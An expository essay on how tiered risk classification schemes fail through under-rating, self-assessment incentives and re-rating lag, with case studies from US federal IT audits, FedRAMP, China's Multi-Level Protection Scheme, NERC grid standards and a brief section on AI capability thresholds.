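# How Tiered Risk Classification Schemes Fare When Systems Change

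## How a tiered scheme works and how a rating goes wrong

A tiered risk classification scheme sorts systems, such as dams, banks, chemical plants, government databases or AI models, by how much harm they could do. Each tier has its own required safeguards, which are stricter for more dangerous systems. A system's rating is the decision that places it in a tier. A rating can be wrong from the start, or become wrong later because the system or the world around it has changed.

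### The parts of a scheme

A scheme usually starts by measuring the harm a failure could cause, and often the likelihood of failure as well. Many regulators also score how well a firm's managers control its risks, and lower the overall risk rating if they trust the management, as the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin (2010) describe in *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation*.

The regulator, a hired third party or the system's owner then does the rating. Black and Baldwin note that firms in England and Ireland often do their own environmental scoring. From here on, self-assessment means rating by the party that must pay for the safeguards the rating triggers.

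The cut-offs between tiers can be descriptions or numbers. The US standards agency NIST uses low, moderate and high in its *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*. Low means that a breach would probably have only a limited adverse effect, and raters have to judge what counts as limited. A bright-line criterion is a measurable cut-off, so it leaves raters little discretion. It can be set in megawatts of generating capacity, a bank's total assets, or the training compute of an AI model, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Three tiers are common, but Britain's former financial regulator, the Financial Services Authority, had fifteen categories.

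Each tier has its own safeguards, such as more frequent inspections, backup equipment or extra testing. The scheme also has a trigger for re-rating (making the rating decision again), such as a set date, a modification to the system or an accident. Under-rating means placing a system in a lower tier than its risk warrants under the scheme's own criteria, and over-rating means placing it in a higher one.

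Regulators accept the complexity of a tiered scheme mainly because they cannot enforce every rule in every firm at all times. They have always had to choose, and a tiered scheme puts the choice in writing. As an example of the alternative, Black described a legal services regulator that reviewed its own inspections and found that staff spent most of the summer months at firms by the seaside (*Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*, an interview with The Regulatory Review). A uniform rule, such as one inspection a year for everybody, is clear and easy to write, but it wastes effort on harmless systems and gives too little to dangerous ones. Low-risk firms and activities tend to make up most of the regulated population, according to *When Risk-Based Regulation Aims Low* (Black and Baldwin, 2012), so lighter treatment at the bottom saves regulators and owners a good deal of money and staff time.

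A regulator can rate risks correctly and still not know where oversight will do the most good. In their 2010 article, Black and Baldwin imagine two companies, one with 80 units of risk and one with 90. Spending £5,000 on the first, which is well organised and on a single site, cuts its risk to 20. Spending the same amount on the second, which is disorganised and spread across multiple sites, cuts its risk only to 70. A regulator who always starts with the highest score would spend the money on the second company and remove 20 units of risk instead of 60.

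### Three ways into the wrong tier

Suppose a town engineer rates a pumping station low because it serves only 900 homes, not knowing that it also supplies the hospital. The rating is wrong from the start, and better information would have prevented the error.

Suppose a warehouse holding more than 10 tonnes of solvent must have a fire-suppression system, which costs $400,000. The owner has 12 tonnes and reports 9.8. The rating is wrong because the person reporting the figure gains from a low rating. Better information would not help, since she already knows the true figure. If many owners do the same, the records will show bunching, an unusual number of warehouses just below the cut-off, which is a sign that owners are avoiding the higher tier. Some may be avoiding it honestly, by keeping only 9.8 tonnes in stock. Their ratings are correct, although a warehouse with 9.8 tonnes is hardly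 safer than one with 10.1.

A correct rating can also go out of date. Inspectors rate a fuel depot as medium risk, and they are right. Ten years later the depot belongs in the high tier, though nobody has erred or lied. There are several ways this could have happened:

- The owner redesigned the depot and now stores petrol where it used to store diesel.
- The depot grew, from four tanks to twelve.
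- Its surroundings changed, because a school opened across the road.
- The measuring scale aged. The table behind the ratings predates accidents in which fuel vapour travelled much farther than its designers assumed.

The cause matters because it affects who can notice the problem. The owner knows about new tanks and new fuels, so a duty to report modifications may be enough to prompt a re-rating. That duty doesn't apply when the school opens, because the owner hasn't modified anything. An inspector who follows the old table won't discover that the table is wrong.

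Black and Baldwin call this last danger "model myopia", meaning that officials become committed to a set of risk indicators drawn from the past. Their main example is the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Securitisation, the bundling of loans into tradable securities, was concentrating risk, while regulators assumed that it spread risk more widely and made the system safer. One partial remedy is to inspect some firms at random, including firms with low scores, though Black and Baldwin add that this works only if the inspectors look beyond the usual checklist. Another is to record which way a risk is heading. Most regulators' scores did not include this at the time, but those of Canada's banking regulator did.

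### When under-rating pays

The warehouse owner's temptation can be written as an inequality. Under-rating pays when

S > p × F

where S is the safeguard cost she saves, p is the chance that someone detects the false rating, and F is the penalty if they do. She saves $400,000. If the chance of detection is 20% and the fine is $1 million, the expected penalty is $200,000, and she comes out $200,000 ahead on average. To remove the gain, the regulator must raise the chance of detection to 40%, or the fine to $2 million, or some mixture of the two. If the regulator also makes her install the system once she is caught, S shrinks to what she saved by the delay.

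The reasoning comes from the economics of crime, particularly Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment*. Stigler (1974) gives the simplest version in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, where a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction is roughly an expected punishment of $100. Stigler reports Becker's formula for the expected utility of an offence as pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where p is the chance of conviction, Y the gain, f the fine and U the value the offender places on money. If each dollar counts the same, this comes to Y − pf, which is positive exactly when the inequality above holds. An owner who dreads a ruinous fine will be more careful than the inequality predicts. Stigler adds that enforcement is expensive, which is why regulators do not simply push p towards certainty.

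The same calculation applies to pollution violations, although they don't involve false ratings, and real figures are available for them. Nathan Atkinson's *Profiting from Pollution* examines US civil enforcement cases under the Clean Air Act and finds that in 36% of them the violation was profitable even after the firm had paid its fine. The government had caught these firms, so p was effectively 1, and the penalty was still too small. One of them, the copper company ASARCO, put off about $150 million of compliance spending for years, a delay that Atkinson estimates was worth $32.5 million to the company. It paid a $4.5 million penalty and had to spend $9 million on local projects. Atkinson also cites a study of the chemical company DuPont, in which Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales calculate that the company could expect to profit from polluting if the chance of detection was below 19%.

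Using an outside auditor does not remove the incentive if the owner pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues) compared the auditors' figures with independent measurements. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did. They reported nearly three-quarters of plants as just below the limit, when only 19% were.

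The researchers then moved 233 of 473 plants, picked at random, to a new system. Auditors were assigned to plants at random and paid from a common pool, independent engineers re-measured a fifth of the readings, and in the second year accurate auditors earned a bonus. False passes fell by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more accurately under the new one, so better auditors are unlikely to explain the difference. The plants also cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from the re-measurement and how much from the pay.

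The inequality leaves out a good deal, including honest error, which is common even among raters with nothing to gain. According to Black and Baldwin, some regulators reviewed their supervisors' past assessments and found that the supervisors had routinely overestimated the quality of firms' controls, by about 30%. Rules can be hard to apply even in good faith. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of practitioners classifying AI systems under the European Union's AI Act, describes the task as "far from straightforward".

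It also leaves out reputation and social norms. Gray and Shadbegian (2005), writing about paper mills, describe the long-standing puzzle of why most firms seem to comply even though penalties are limited. Researchers outside economics have credited social norms and corporate culture. Atkinson is more sceptical that reputation matters, at least for pollution, and cites evidence that the market imposes no meaningful reputational penalty for it. Liability is another omission. The neighbours may sue for far more than the fine, but only if the warehouse burns down.

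Black told The Regulatory Review that regulators become cautious and rate risks higher because they fear something going wrong on their watch. Black also said that divisions within an agency tend to argue that their own area is high risk because that attracts resources. Inflated ratings draw inspectors away from the systems that need them.

### Re-rating lag

An honest and competent rater will still be late if the risk is growing. Re-rating lag is the time from when a system's risk passes a tier boundary to when the stricter safeguards are in force. Suppose that risk doubles every d months, that reviews come every T months, and that new safeguards take L months to put in place. In the worst case the system crosses the boundary the day after a review. It then waits T months for the next review and L months more for the safeguards. Over that time its risk can grow by a factor of up to

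2^((T + L) / d)

With d = 6, T = 12 and L = 3, the exponent is 15/6, or 2.5, and the factor is about 5.7. The system would be running on the lower tier's safeguards at nearly six times the risk meant to trigger the higher tier's.

| Doubling time (months) | Time between reviews (months) | Time to add safeguards (months) | Growth in risk before safeguards apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 3 | 5.7 times |
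| 6 | 6 | 3 | 2.8 times |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 4 times |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 32 times |
| 120 | 12 | 3 | 1.1 times |

An annual review is adequate for a risk that doubles in ten years but nearly useless for one that doubles in three months. Preparing the safeguards in advance helps, but in the six-month example, reviewing twice a year helps more.

The formula assumes that risk doubles at a steady rate, which few real risks do. A risk may level off, or a redesign may multiply it all at once. After a sudden jump, the lag determines how long people are exposed to the higher risk but not how high it climbs. The formula also assumes that the review gets the answer right and that nobody spends months disputing it.

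### Capability thresholds in AI

Since 2023, AI developers have applied the same design to their own models. A capability threshold is a described level of AI ability that triggers stricter safeguards once a model reaches it; a typical one is the ability to help a novice create a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, counted twelve published company policies on severe AI risks and found such thresholds in nine. Developers generally test and rate their own models (self-assessment), and the tests do not always give a clear answer. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their models had crossed a threshold, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Applying the higher tier's safeguards because of that doubt is a precautionary upgrade. The developer also writes the scale and can rewrite it. *Silent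 Revision* (2026), which tracks changes in these policies, quotes a threshold that once applied to a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially. The later version says only "has been used", so a model with the ability would no longer meet the threshold until somebody had used it that way.

### The choice of cases

Six schemes from outside AI are useful comparisons because each has written tiers and a public record of how some of its ratings held up. They cover government computer systems in the United States and China, assets that power companies judge to be critical, chemical plants that supplied the data for their own ratings, dams with growing populations downstream, the Boeing 737 MAX control system that changed after its hazard rating, and Silicon Valley Bank, which grew through several supervisory tiers. The AI cases are laws that sort systems by training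 compute and declared use, Anthropic's capability thresholds, and OpenAI's High and Critical levels.

Choosing cases by their public record favours failures. Black (2014), in *Learning from Regulatory Disasters*, selected five disasters partly because an independent body had investigated each one at length, and such investigations are not held when nothing goes wrong. Success is also hard to prove. Black and Baldwin observe that a year without a salmonella outbreak may be due to inspectors, demanding retailers, the food producers themselves or luck. The cases can therefore show how ratings go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens.

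## Government computer systems in the United States and China

Every US federal agency must rate its own computer systems before it decides how to protect them, and it also pays for the protection. Each large agency has an inspector general, an independent auditor whose office (OIG) publishes most of its findings. Several of these offices have later checked the ratings. In China, the operator also proposes a grade first, but outside experts and the police review most grades before they become final.

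### How the American rating works

The low, moderate and high levels come from FIPS 199, a 2004 NIST standard. The rater first lists the types of information a system holds, such as medical records or payroll data. For each type, she separately rates the harm that would result if outsiders saw the information (a loss of confidentiality), if somebody altered or destroyed it (a loss of integrity), and if the people who need it could not reach it (a loss of availability). Limited harm is rated low, serious harm moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm high. NIST adds examples to each definition. Significant harm to people, for instance, is moderate unless it involves death or life-threatening injury, which makes it high.

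One of NIST's examples is a power plant whose control system distributes electricity to a large military installation. The system holds sensor readings and some routine office information.

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | Not applicable | High | High |
| Office information | Low | Low | Low |
| Whole system (highest in each column) | Low | High | High |
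| Whole system after managers' adjustment | Moderate | High | High |

The managers raise confidentiality to moderate because an intruder could also learn how the system works. A second standard, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), then sets the system's overall level at the highest of the three, so the control system is rated high. NIST chose this rule because the three kinds of loss depend on one another. An intruder who steals an administrator's password, for example, can usually go on to change the data or shut the system down.

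The overall level determines which baseline, or standard list of security controls, the agency must start from. The *Baseline coverage heat map* on cyber.trackr.live, an independent catalogue of the controls, lists 149 items in the low baseline, 287 in the moderate one and 370 in the high one, including enhancements, which are add-ons to a basic control. Moving from low to moderate therefore adds 138 items, and moving from moderate to high adds another 83. Access control alone has 11 items at the low level, 39 at moderate and 46 at high. Item counts are only a rough guide to cost, since one item may be a written policy and another may require new equipment. Agencies can also tailor the list, for instance by substituting a control that gives comparable protection.

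Under the highest-of-three rule, a single sensitive type of information can raise the rating of a whole system. A rater who leaves that type off the list can therefore lower the rating by one or two tiers, even if the rest of the assessment is correct.

### What auditors found when they checked

*EPA's Emergency Response Systems at Risk of Having Inadequate Security Controls* (2021), by the Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Inspector General, covers 22 security plans from three of the agency's offices. The auditors questioned the ratings of six systems, all from the office responsible for hazardous waste and chemical accidents. Five of the six support emergency response, and the office had rated four of those low and one moderate. One of the five, VIPER, sends readings of hazardous material in air and water from field sensors to computers. The agency has used it during hurricanes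 and at the Super Bowl.

NIST's guidance gives emergency response information a starting rating of high for both integrity and availability, so a system that holds this information also starts at high. An agency may lower the rating if it documents why. The office had not listed emergency response as an information type for any of the five systems. For the one system it rated moderate, a portal for emergency managers, it had first arrived at high and then lowered the rating without recording a reason. The portal's owner told the auditors that security staff did not think the portal needed a high rating.

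The office also said it had rated its web-based operations centre low because the Coast Guard passes on the same information by telephone. A second channel does reduce the harm from a failure, but under NIST's rules an agency counts such substitutes later, when it chooses controls. If it counts them in the rating, it never has to consider the controls listed for the higher tier. The auditors found that the office had considered only the controls for the levels it had assigned.

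Part of the problem was that nobody involved knew both the system's purpose and the security rules well. NIST expects the agency's chief information security officer and the officials who run the mission to take part in the rating, but at the EPA neither did. The office said the chief information security officer did not know its data. The office's own information security officer said a system's users would not know enough about security to help rate it.

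The auditors did not re-rate the systems themselves, and they concluded only that the ratings were at risk of being too low. They had reached a firmer conclusion in 2018 about another EPA system, e-Manifest, which tracks shipments of hazardous waste. They found that its rating was too low to protect the data, and that the raters had given too little thought to how terrorists or other criminals might use it. The raters had also overlooked later uses of the system, such as by emergency crews at transport accidents.

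Some agencies had no rating to check. NARA OIG's *Audit of NARA's Information System Inventory* (2016) found that the National Archives' central list gave no rating for 47 of its 67 systems. When the auditor asked each part of the agency what systems it ran, the replies listed 142. The auditor did not fully verify them, so that figure is an estimate of how many systems might belong on the central list. Most replies included ratings, but some of the people who supplied them said they had used their best judgment, and the form meant to guide them left out some of NIST's information types. The agency's main network was rated low on the central list but moderate in the technology office's reply.

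The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, did better. TVA OIG's *Information Systems Categorization Process* (2019) describes a clearly documented rating process that the security staff understood well. NIST advises revisiting a rating at least every three years, or sooner after a significant change. The auditors confirmed that staff had revisited 32 of 37 ratings within three years. Staff had not revisited three of the other five because those ratings were already low, and they had decided to look first at systems with higher ratings or none.

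That is a sensible way to spend limited time if the low ratings are right, but if a system is wrongly rated low, that rating is the reason nobody checks it. The company also had a backlog of 140 items it had never rated: 75 websites, 19 systems related to private information and 46 components of larger systems.

In these three agencies, the auditors mostly describe missing records, weak training and skipped steps. They do not accuse anyone of choosing a low rating to save money, although the incentive inequality would predict this where nobody checks. Auditors also look mainly for under-rating, so their reports contain little information on how many systems have more protection than they need.

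### The Federal Aviation Administration's first high ratings

For years, the branch of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that runs air traffic control rated all its systems low or moderate, including many that provide safety-critical services, according to DOT OIG, the Transportation Department's inspector general. In August 2017, thirteen years after NIST published the standard, the FAA told managers that it was raising 61 systems to high. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reports that many system owners appealed to an internal board in January 2018 and that 50 of the 61 were ultimately rated high.

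The appeals could mean that the FAA had rated eleven systems too high, or that their owners persuaded it to move the systems out of an expensive tier. The public can't tell which, because the inspector general redacted much of the audit for security reasons. The FAA kept the other 50 systems in the high tier even though the people who would have to do the extra work could appeal. That is better evidence that most of the 61 had originally been rated too low.

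The FAA did not immediately put in place all the safeguards that the new ratings required. In April 2026, the inspector general reported that the agency had still not fully implemented 1,836 of the 16,245 controls required for 45 high-rated air traffic systems, or 11.3%, according to AIN (2026), an aviation news outlet. Fifteen of the systems were still using an outdated edition of NIST's control list, according to Unmanned Airspace. MeriTalk's *FAA Falls Short on Securing 45 Critical Systems, OIG Says* reports that 38 of them lacked up-to-date documentation for the high controls.

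Most of the controls were in place by then, and a missing document does not necessarily mean that a safeguard is missing. Still, more than eight years had passed since the FAA announced the higher ratings. For parts of the air traffic system, adding the safeguards has taken longer than the three years NIST allows between reviews, so more frequent reviews would not have removed most of the re-rating lag.

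### A patient-complaints system with access to medical records

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the US armed forces. Its patient advocates handle complaints and record them in a system called PATS-R. PATS-R connects to the department's main patient record system, which has a high rating, and lets some users open veterans' medical records. VA OIG's *Audit of Security and Access Controls for the Patient Advocate Tracking System-Replacement* (2026) traces how PATS-R came to have a low rating.

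In January 2023 the system's owner, its security officer and a privacy officer completed a privacy assessment. They noted that PATS-R contained medication and medical records and that a breach might lead to serious harm or identity theft, and they recommended a high rating. Officials in the department's technology office kept the rating at low.

In November 2023 the department moved PATS-R from its own stand-alone equipment to a cloud platform and gave another office responsibility for it. Both NIST's guidance and the department's policy called for a new assessment at that point. The system owner did not do one and could not justify the omission when the auditors asked her in September 2025. The team taking over had asked for the memo recording the system's rating, but none existed.

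The audit's detailed findings show that the system was already wrongly rated low at least ten months before this move, when officials rejected advice to rate it high, although the audit's summary dates the error to the move. The move should have prompted a re-rating but didn't, which was a second failure. The audit does not establish when the department first chose the low rating, so the error may go back to the system's launch. A 2017 audit had found a similar lapse with the previous version of the system, which the department was running without a formal authorisation or the mandatory risk assessment.

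The department's procedures may have made a low rating attractive. The technology office treated PATS-R as an "assess-only minor application", a category of smaller programs that inherit many of their controls from the platform that hosts them. Its procedures, as of January 2025, admit only low and moderate systems to that category, so a high rating would presumably have meant a fuller and slower approval. The auditors do not say that this influenced anyone, and the officials gave no reason for rejecting the 2023 advice.

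The auditors raised the problem in March 2025, at the start of their work, and the department moved the system up to moderate that month. By then, the system had remained at low for 26 months after the recommendation to rate it high. NIST's three-year limit, counted from the 2023 assessment, would not have required another review until January 2026.

The officials thought a moderate rating was enough because PATS-R limits what each user can see according to their job. In May 2025 the auditors watched a demonstration of that limit. A coordinator had ticked the box to hide medical records from a former nurse manager who had changed jobs and no longer needed them, but the former manager could still open them. The department showed the auditors a working version in December 2025. For about nine months, the moderate rating rested partly on a safeguard that did not work. The EPA made a similar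 mistake with the telephone line, although the line itself worked.

It is less clear than the history suggests whether the right level is moderate or high. NIST's examples point to moderate, because identity theft is a serious harm but rarely threatens life. The 2023 assessment and the link to a high-rated record system point to high. VA OIG says only that moderate may be insufficient. It recommended that the department determine the correct level, and that recommendation was still open when it published its report in July 2026. The report describes a potential exposure of veterans' data and does not report a breach.

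Much of the risk may also have been unnecessary. The auditors surveyed 261 users, and 190 replied. Of those who replied, 77% had never looked at medical records through PATS-R and did not know they could, and 89% said losing the access would not affect their work. Removing the access for most users would lower the risk, which reclassifying the system would not do.

### What the rules require when a system changes

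The last step in NIST's risk management process is continuous monitoring. After an official authorises a system to run, its owner must track threats, scan for weaknesses and check that the controls still work. A significant change should also prompt a review of the system's rating. NIST defines this as a change "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system", wording that FedRAMP quoted in a 2025 draft. The owner has to decide whether a change meets that definition. At Veterans Affairs, a move to the cloud did not lead to a re-rating even though it clearly met the definition.

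FedRAMP is the federal programme that vets commercial cloud services so that agencies do not each have to do all the vetting themselves. It long required cloud companies to get the government's permission before making a significant change. This protected agencies from surprises but delayed improvements. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) calls the requirement one of the largest historical incentives for companies to build separate government versions of their services.

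The 2025 draft proposed replacing permission with notification for most changes. FedRAMP opened the new process to providers generally in February 2026, as an option, and wrote it into the rules it published that June. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), providers that already hold a certification must follow it from 1 January 2027, with a grace period after that. The provider sorts each change into one of four types:

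| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Regular software patches | No notice |
| Adaptive | Adding models to an approved AI service, with no new service seeing agency data | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI feature that uses agency data in a new way | Give notice 30 business days before starting and again 10 days before, then report afterwards |
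| Change of certification class | Moving the whole service to a higher tier | Obtain a new assessment |

A change of tier is therefore the only kind of change a provider cannot make just by giving notice. The weak point is that providers classify their own changes. Agencies get at least six weeks' warning if a provider calls a change transformative, but hear about it only afterwards if the provider calls the same change adaptive. Providers must keep records of how they classified their changes and show them to FedRAMP on request, and FedRAMP can reinstate advance approval for a provider under a corrective plan. For transformative changes, the rules recommend but do not require an outside assessor where human judgment is needed.

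The wording of the AI example in the adaptive row would let a provider add a far more capable model to an approved service and tell agencies afterwards, provided the data stays within the same services. The rule covers where federal data goes, which is reasonable for a data security programme, but not what the new model can do. Providers also classify changes one at a time, so a service could change a great deal through small steps, none of which requires a new assessment. Independent assessors would then have to catch the overall change in their periodic assessments.

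FedRAMP has also replaced the words low, moderate and high with four certification classes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that class A is a new entry class and that B and C correspond to the old low and moderate. Class D is the highest. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that an agency using a certified cloud service must still rate its own system separately, and that using the same words for both had blurred the difference. A cloud platform can have excellent security, but the harm from a leak depends on what the agency stores there. PATS-R could inherit controls from its new platform, but somebody at Veterans Affairs still had to decide how sensitive the medical records were.

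### China's Multi-Level Protection Scheme

China's Multi-Level Protection Scheme applies to private companies as well as government bodies. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, set out its main procedures with three other agencies in 2007, and the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 gave it a firmer legal basis. It has five levels, with 5 the most serious. The national grading guide of 2020 bases them on who would suffer from a failure and how badly:

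| Who or what suffers | Ordinary harm | Serious harm | Especially serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals and organisations | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Social order and the public interest | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| National security | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The operator grades the system twice, once for damage to its information and once for disruption of its service, and the higher grade counts. The American rule also takes the highest grade, but across three objectives instead of two. Under FIPS 199, a threat to one person's life can be enough for the top tier, but under the Chinese guide, harm that falls only on particular individuals or organisations cannot take a system above level 2, however severe it is. A system holding medical records could still reach level 3 if the reviewers regarded a large leak as serious harm to the public interest.

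An operator can assign level 1 itself. For level 2 and above, it must submit its proposed grade to a panel of experts, get approval from its sector's regulator if it has one, and file the grade with the police, who can send back a grade they consider inaccurate. Under the 2007 rules, a level 3 system needs a security test at least once a year and a level 4 system at least every six months, while level 5 follows special requirements. Police inspections at levels 3 and 4 are supposed to check whether the system's security needs have changed and whether its grade is still accurate. The operator must also regrade the system if changes to its data or services could alter the harm a failure would cause.

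In principle, this addresses several of the failures that the American audits found. An expert panel might have asked why the EPA had not listed emergency response as an information type, and a police filing would have left a record of the PATS-R rating. However, the operator still supplies the system description that the experts and police read, and it usually arranges the expert review itself.

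There is much less public evidence on whether the Chinese checks work. Penalty notices show that the police enforce the procedure. In July 2017, for example, police in Shantou warned a technology company that had filed a level 3 system in 2015 and then skipped its regular tests, though the system's grade may well have been correct. Such notices tend to be short and often omit the company's name, so outsiders can seldom judge whether the grade fitted the system. They do not show how often systems are graded too low, or document a wrong grade in as much detail as the PATS-R audit.

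The penalties were also small for a long time. Until the end of 2025, the Cybersecurity Law capped the fine on an organisation for neglecting its basic protection duties at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), and the police could fine it only if it refused to correct the problem or had caused harm. Amendments in force since January 2026 raise the fines considerably. An operator tempted to under-grade a system would probably choose level 2 over level 3, because the yearly test becomes compulsory at level 3. A large number of level 2 systems would not prove under-grading, since most systems may belong there. To check, someone independent would have to re-grade a sample of them.

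## Power companies deciding which of their assets are critical

American agencies and Chinese operators propose ratings for their own systems, but they use a scale written by a government body. When North America's power grid got its first mandatory cybersecurity standards in 2008, each power company rated its own systems and also devised the scale. Within about three years, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, replaced these scales with fixed numerical cut-offs. The cut-offs solved much of the original problem but left most of the grid's control systems in the lowest tier. NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator that approves its standards, are still working out how to protect those systems.

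### A list that could be empty

The rating standard, CIP-002-1 (CIP stands for critical infrastructure protection), had two steps. A company first listed its critical assets, meaning the power plants, substations, control centres and other facilities whose loss or damage would affect the reliability of the grid. It then listed its critical cyber assets, meaning the computers that those facilities could not run without and that used a dial-up line or certain kinds of network connection. Seven other standards, on subjects such as staff training, network defences and recovery plans, applied only to these computers. The scheme therefore had two tiers and required no safeguards for the lower one.

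NERC's *Standard CIP-002-2* (2009), a light revision of the original, largely let each company decide which of its assets were critical. The company had to write down a "risk-based assessment methodology", consider certain types of asset, repeat the assessment every year and have a senior manager sign the resulting list. The standard set no cut-offs for what counted as critical, and it allowed the list to be empty.

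### The 2008 survey and Assante's letter

NERC surveyed companies about their lists for the second half of 2008, and the results worried its chief security officer, Michael Assante. His letter to the industry, *Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (2009), reported that only 31% of unaffiliated companies had named a critical asset and only 23% a critical cyber asset. At least one critical asset had been named by 29% of companies that own or run power plants and by under 63% of those that own transmission lines and substations.

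Assante accepted that much of this was innocent, because most of the smaller companies registered with NERC own nothing that deserves the highest priority. But the figures for generation and transmission suggested to him that some companies had left qualifying assets off their lists, and he offered a technical explanation.

Engineers design the grid to survive the loss of its most important single component, so they usually conclude that it could cope without a particular substation and leave that substation off the list of critical assets. That reasoning works well for storms and equipment failures, which mostly affect one thing at a time. But an intruder on a network can reach many devices at once remotely, and can misuse them as well as switch them off. Planners had considered the failure of one protective device in a substation, but Assante wanted them to consider somebody manipulating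 every device in the substation, or in several substations. Accidental failures of a similar kind had already disturbed the grid over wide areas in the previous five years.

He also suspected that companies had started by assuming nothing was critical and then added assets one at a time. He suggested they instead start with every asset on the list and remove only those they could show were not critical. With that default, an asset nobody is sure about gets protection.

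### Small companies, old habits or avoidance

Owners did have a reason to keep their lists short. NERC's audits of the standard would not begin until July 2009, so the chance of detection had been close to zero. The rules also punished companies for adding to their lists, because a company past its compliance deadline had to meet every requirement for a newly named asset immediately or be in violation. NERC admitted in *Newly Identified Critical Assets and Critical Cyber Assets* (2009), a bulletin that Assante co-signed, that this might discourage companies from naming more assets. The penalty in the incentive inequality falls on an owner who under-rates an asset, but this one fell on an owner who corrected the rating. NERC suspended these penalties until April 2010, when a revised version of the standard gave companies time to comply.

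None of this proves that anyone kept a list short on purpose. Dale Peterson, a specialist in industrial control system security, wrote on the day of the letter that he doubted anyone could justify numbers so low. He also knew of several companies that had improved their security without declaring any critical assets. Those companies may have been avoiding paperwork and possible fines more than the cost of protection.

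The best evidence on the ratings came two years later, when NERC reviewed the methods of companies of various sizes and concluded that they generally failed to identify all critical assets. NERC also estimated how many assets its proposed criteria would class as critical. According to FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2011), owners had classed 270 substations of 500 kilovolts (kV) or more as critical, and the new criteria would include 437. By that standard, owners had missed 38% of the substations at the highest voltages. The number of critical control centres would rise from 425 to 553, and the share of substations at 300 kV and above classed as critical would rise from 50% to 70%.

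By contrast, only a quarter of the larger generating units would count as critical under the new criteria, and some smaller ones that owners had listed would drop out. The 29% figure for generation companies is therefore weak evidence that they under-rated their assets, though the evidence against transmission owners is stronger. All these counts are projections from industry surveys, and using them to judge the owners' ratings assumes that the new cut-offs are right. That assumption is debatable for power plants, because their cut-off was based on the loss of a single plant, and Assante had criticised similar reasoning.

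Probably no one can know how much of the under-rating was deliberate, because an owner who wanted a short list of critical assets could give the same engineering argument as one who believed it.

### From advice to fixed cut-offs

NERC first tried nonbinding advice. Its *Security Guideline for the Electricity Sector* (2009) told companies to assume that an attack would succeed and to consider only how bad the consequences would be. It also told them to assess generating units together if they shared a control system, and a footnote warned against choosing criteria that excluded every power plant.

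In February 2011 NERC asked FERC to approve Version 4, which replaced the companies' own methods with 17 bright-line criteria. A power plant was critical if it could generate 1,500 megawatts (MW) or more. NERC based this threshold on the spare capacity that grid operators keep ready for a sudden loss, and estimated that it would cover about 146 generators with 29% of US capacity. Within such a plant, only computers shared between generating units counted, and only if they could affect 1,500 MW within 15 minutes. This excluded equipment such as coal supply controls, which would take longer to affect the plant's output.

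According to FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2012), two power companies, Hydro-Québec and NV Energy, objected that size is a poor measure of how critical an asset is. NV Energy gave the example of its own high-voltage facilities that only serve the end of a line. FERC accepted that the criteria used size but found NERC's reasons for the cut-offs adequate. It had already argued that consistency matters on a connected grid because one company's weak method can endanger its neighbours. FERC did worry that attackers might use a published cut-off to work out which assets need no protection.

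FERC also had NERC's proposed penalties changed, because they set a severity level for failing to produce a list but none for leaving a qualifying asset off it. Under the current standard, the severity of a violation depends on how many systems an owner has missed or put in too low a category.

FERC approved Version 5 in November 2013, before Version 4's start date, so Version 4 never took effect and companies moved straight to Version 5. Version 5 has high, medium and low impact levels, an idea NERC borrowed from NIST, and even low-impact systems must have basic protection. NERC's *Low Impact Criteria Review Report* (2022) describes the scope growing from a small number of critical cyber assets to "literally millions" of devices. Companies now rate each control system rather than the whole site, so a substation can contain both medium and low systems.

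These are the main cut-offs in NERC's *CIP-002-8*, the newest version:

| What the system controls | Cut-off | Level |
|---|---|---|
| A wide region, from a reliability coordinator's control centre | None | High |
| The balance of supply and demand in an area, from a control centre | 3,000 MW of generation | High |
| Several units at one power plant | Could affect 1,500 MW within 15 minutes | Medium |
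| Transmission at 500 kV or more | None | Medium |
| A substation with lines of 200 to 499 kV | Linked to at least three other substations and scores over 3,000 points | Medium |
| Automatic disconnection of customers in an emergency | 300 MW | Medium |
| Other parts of the high-voltage grid that meet no high or medium criterion | None | Low |

Each line of 200 to 299 kV adds 700 points to a substation's score, and each line of 300 to 499 kV adds 1,300. A substation with four 230 kV lines scores 2,800 and is rated low. Adding a fifth raises the score to 3,500 and the rating to medium. Owners must review their ratings at least every 15 months, which is frequent enough for equipment that takes years to build.

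Ratings based on bright-line criteria are easier to audit, but owners still make mistakes. *CIP Compliance Monitoring Updates*, a presentation on lessons from enforcement, describes companies that failed to identify medium-impact systems at plants that a regional coordinator had designated as critical to the grid's operating limits. That criterion has no numerical threshold, and the owner has to act on another organization's study.

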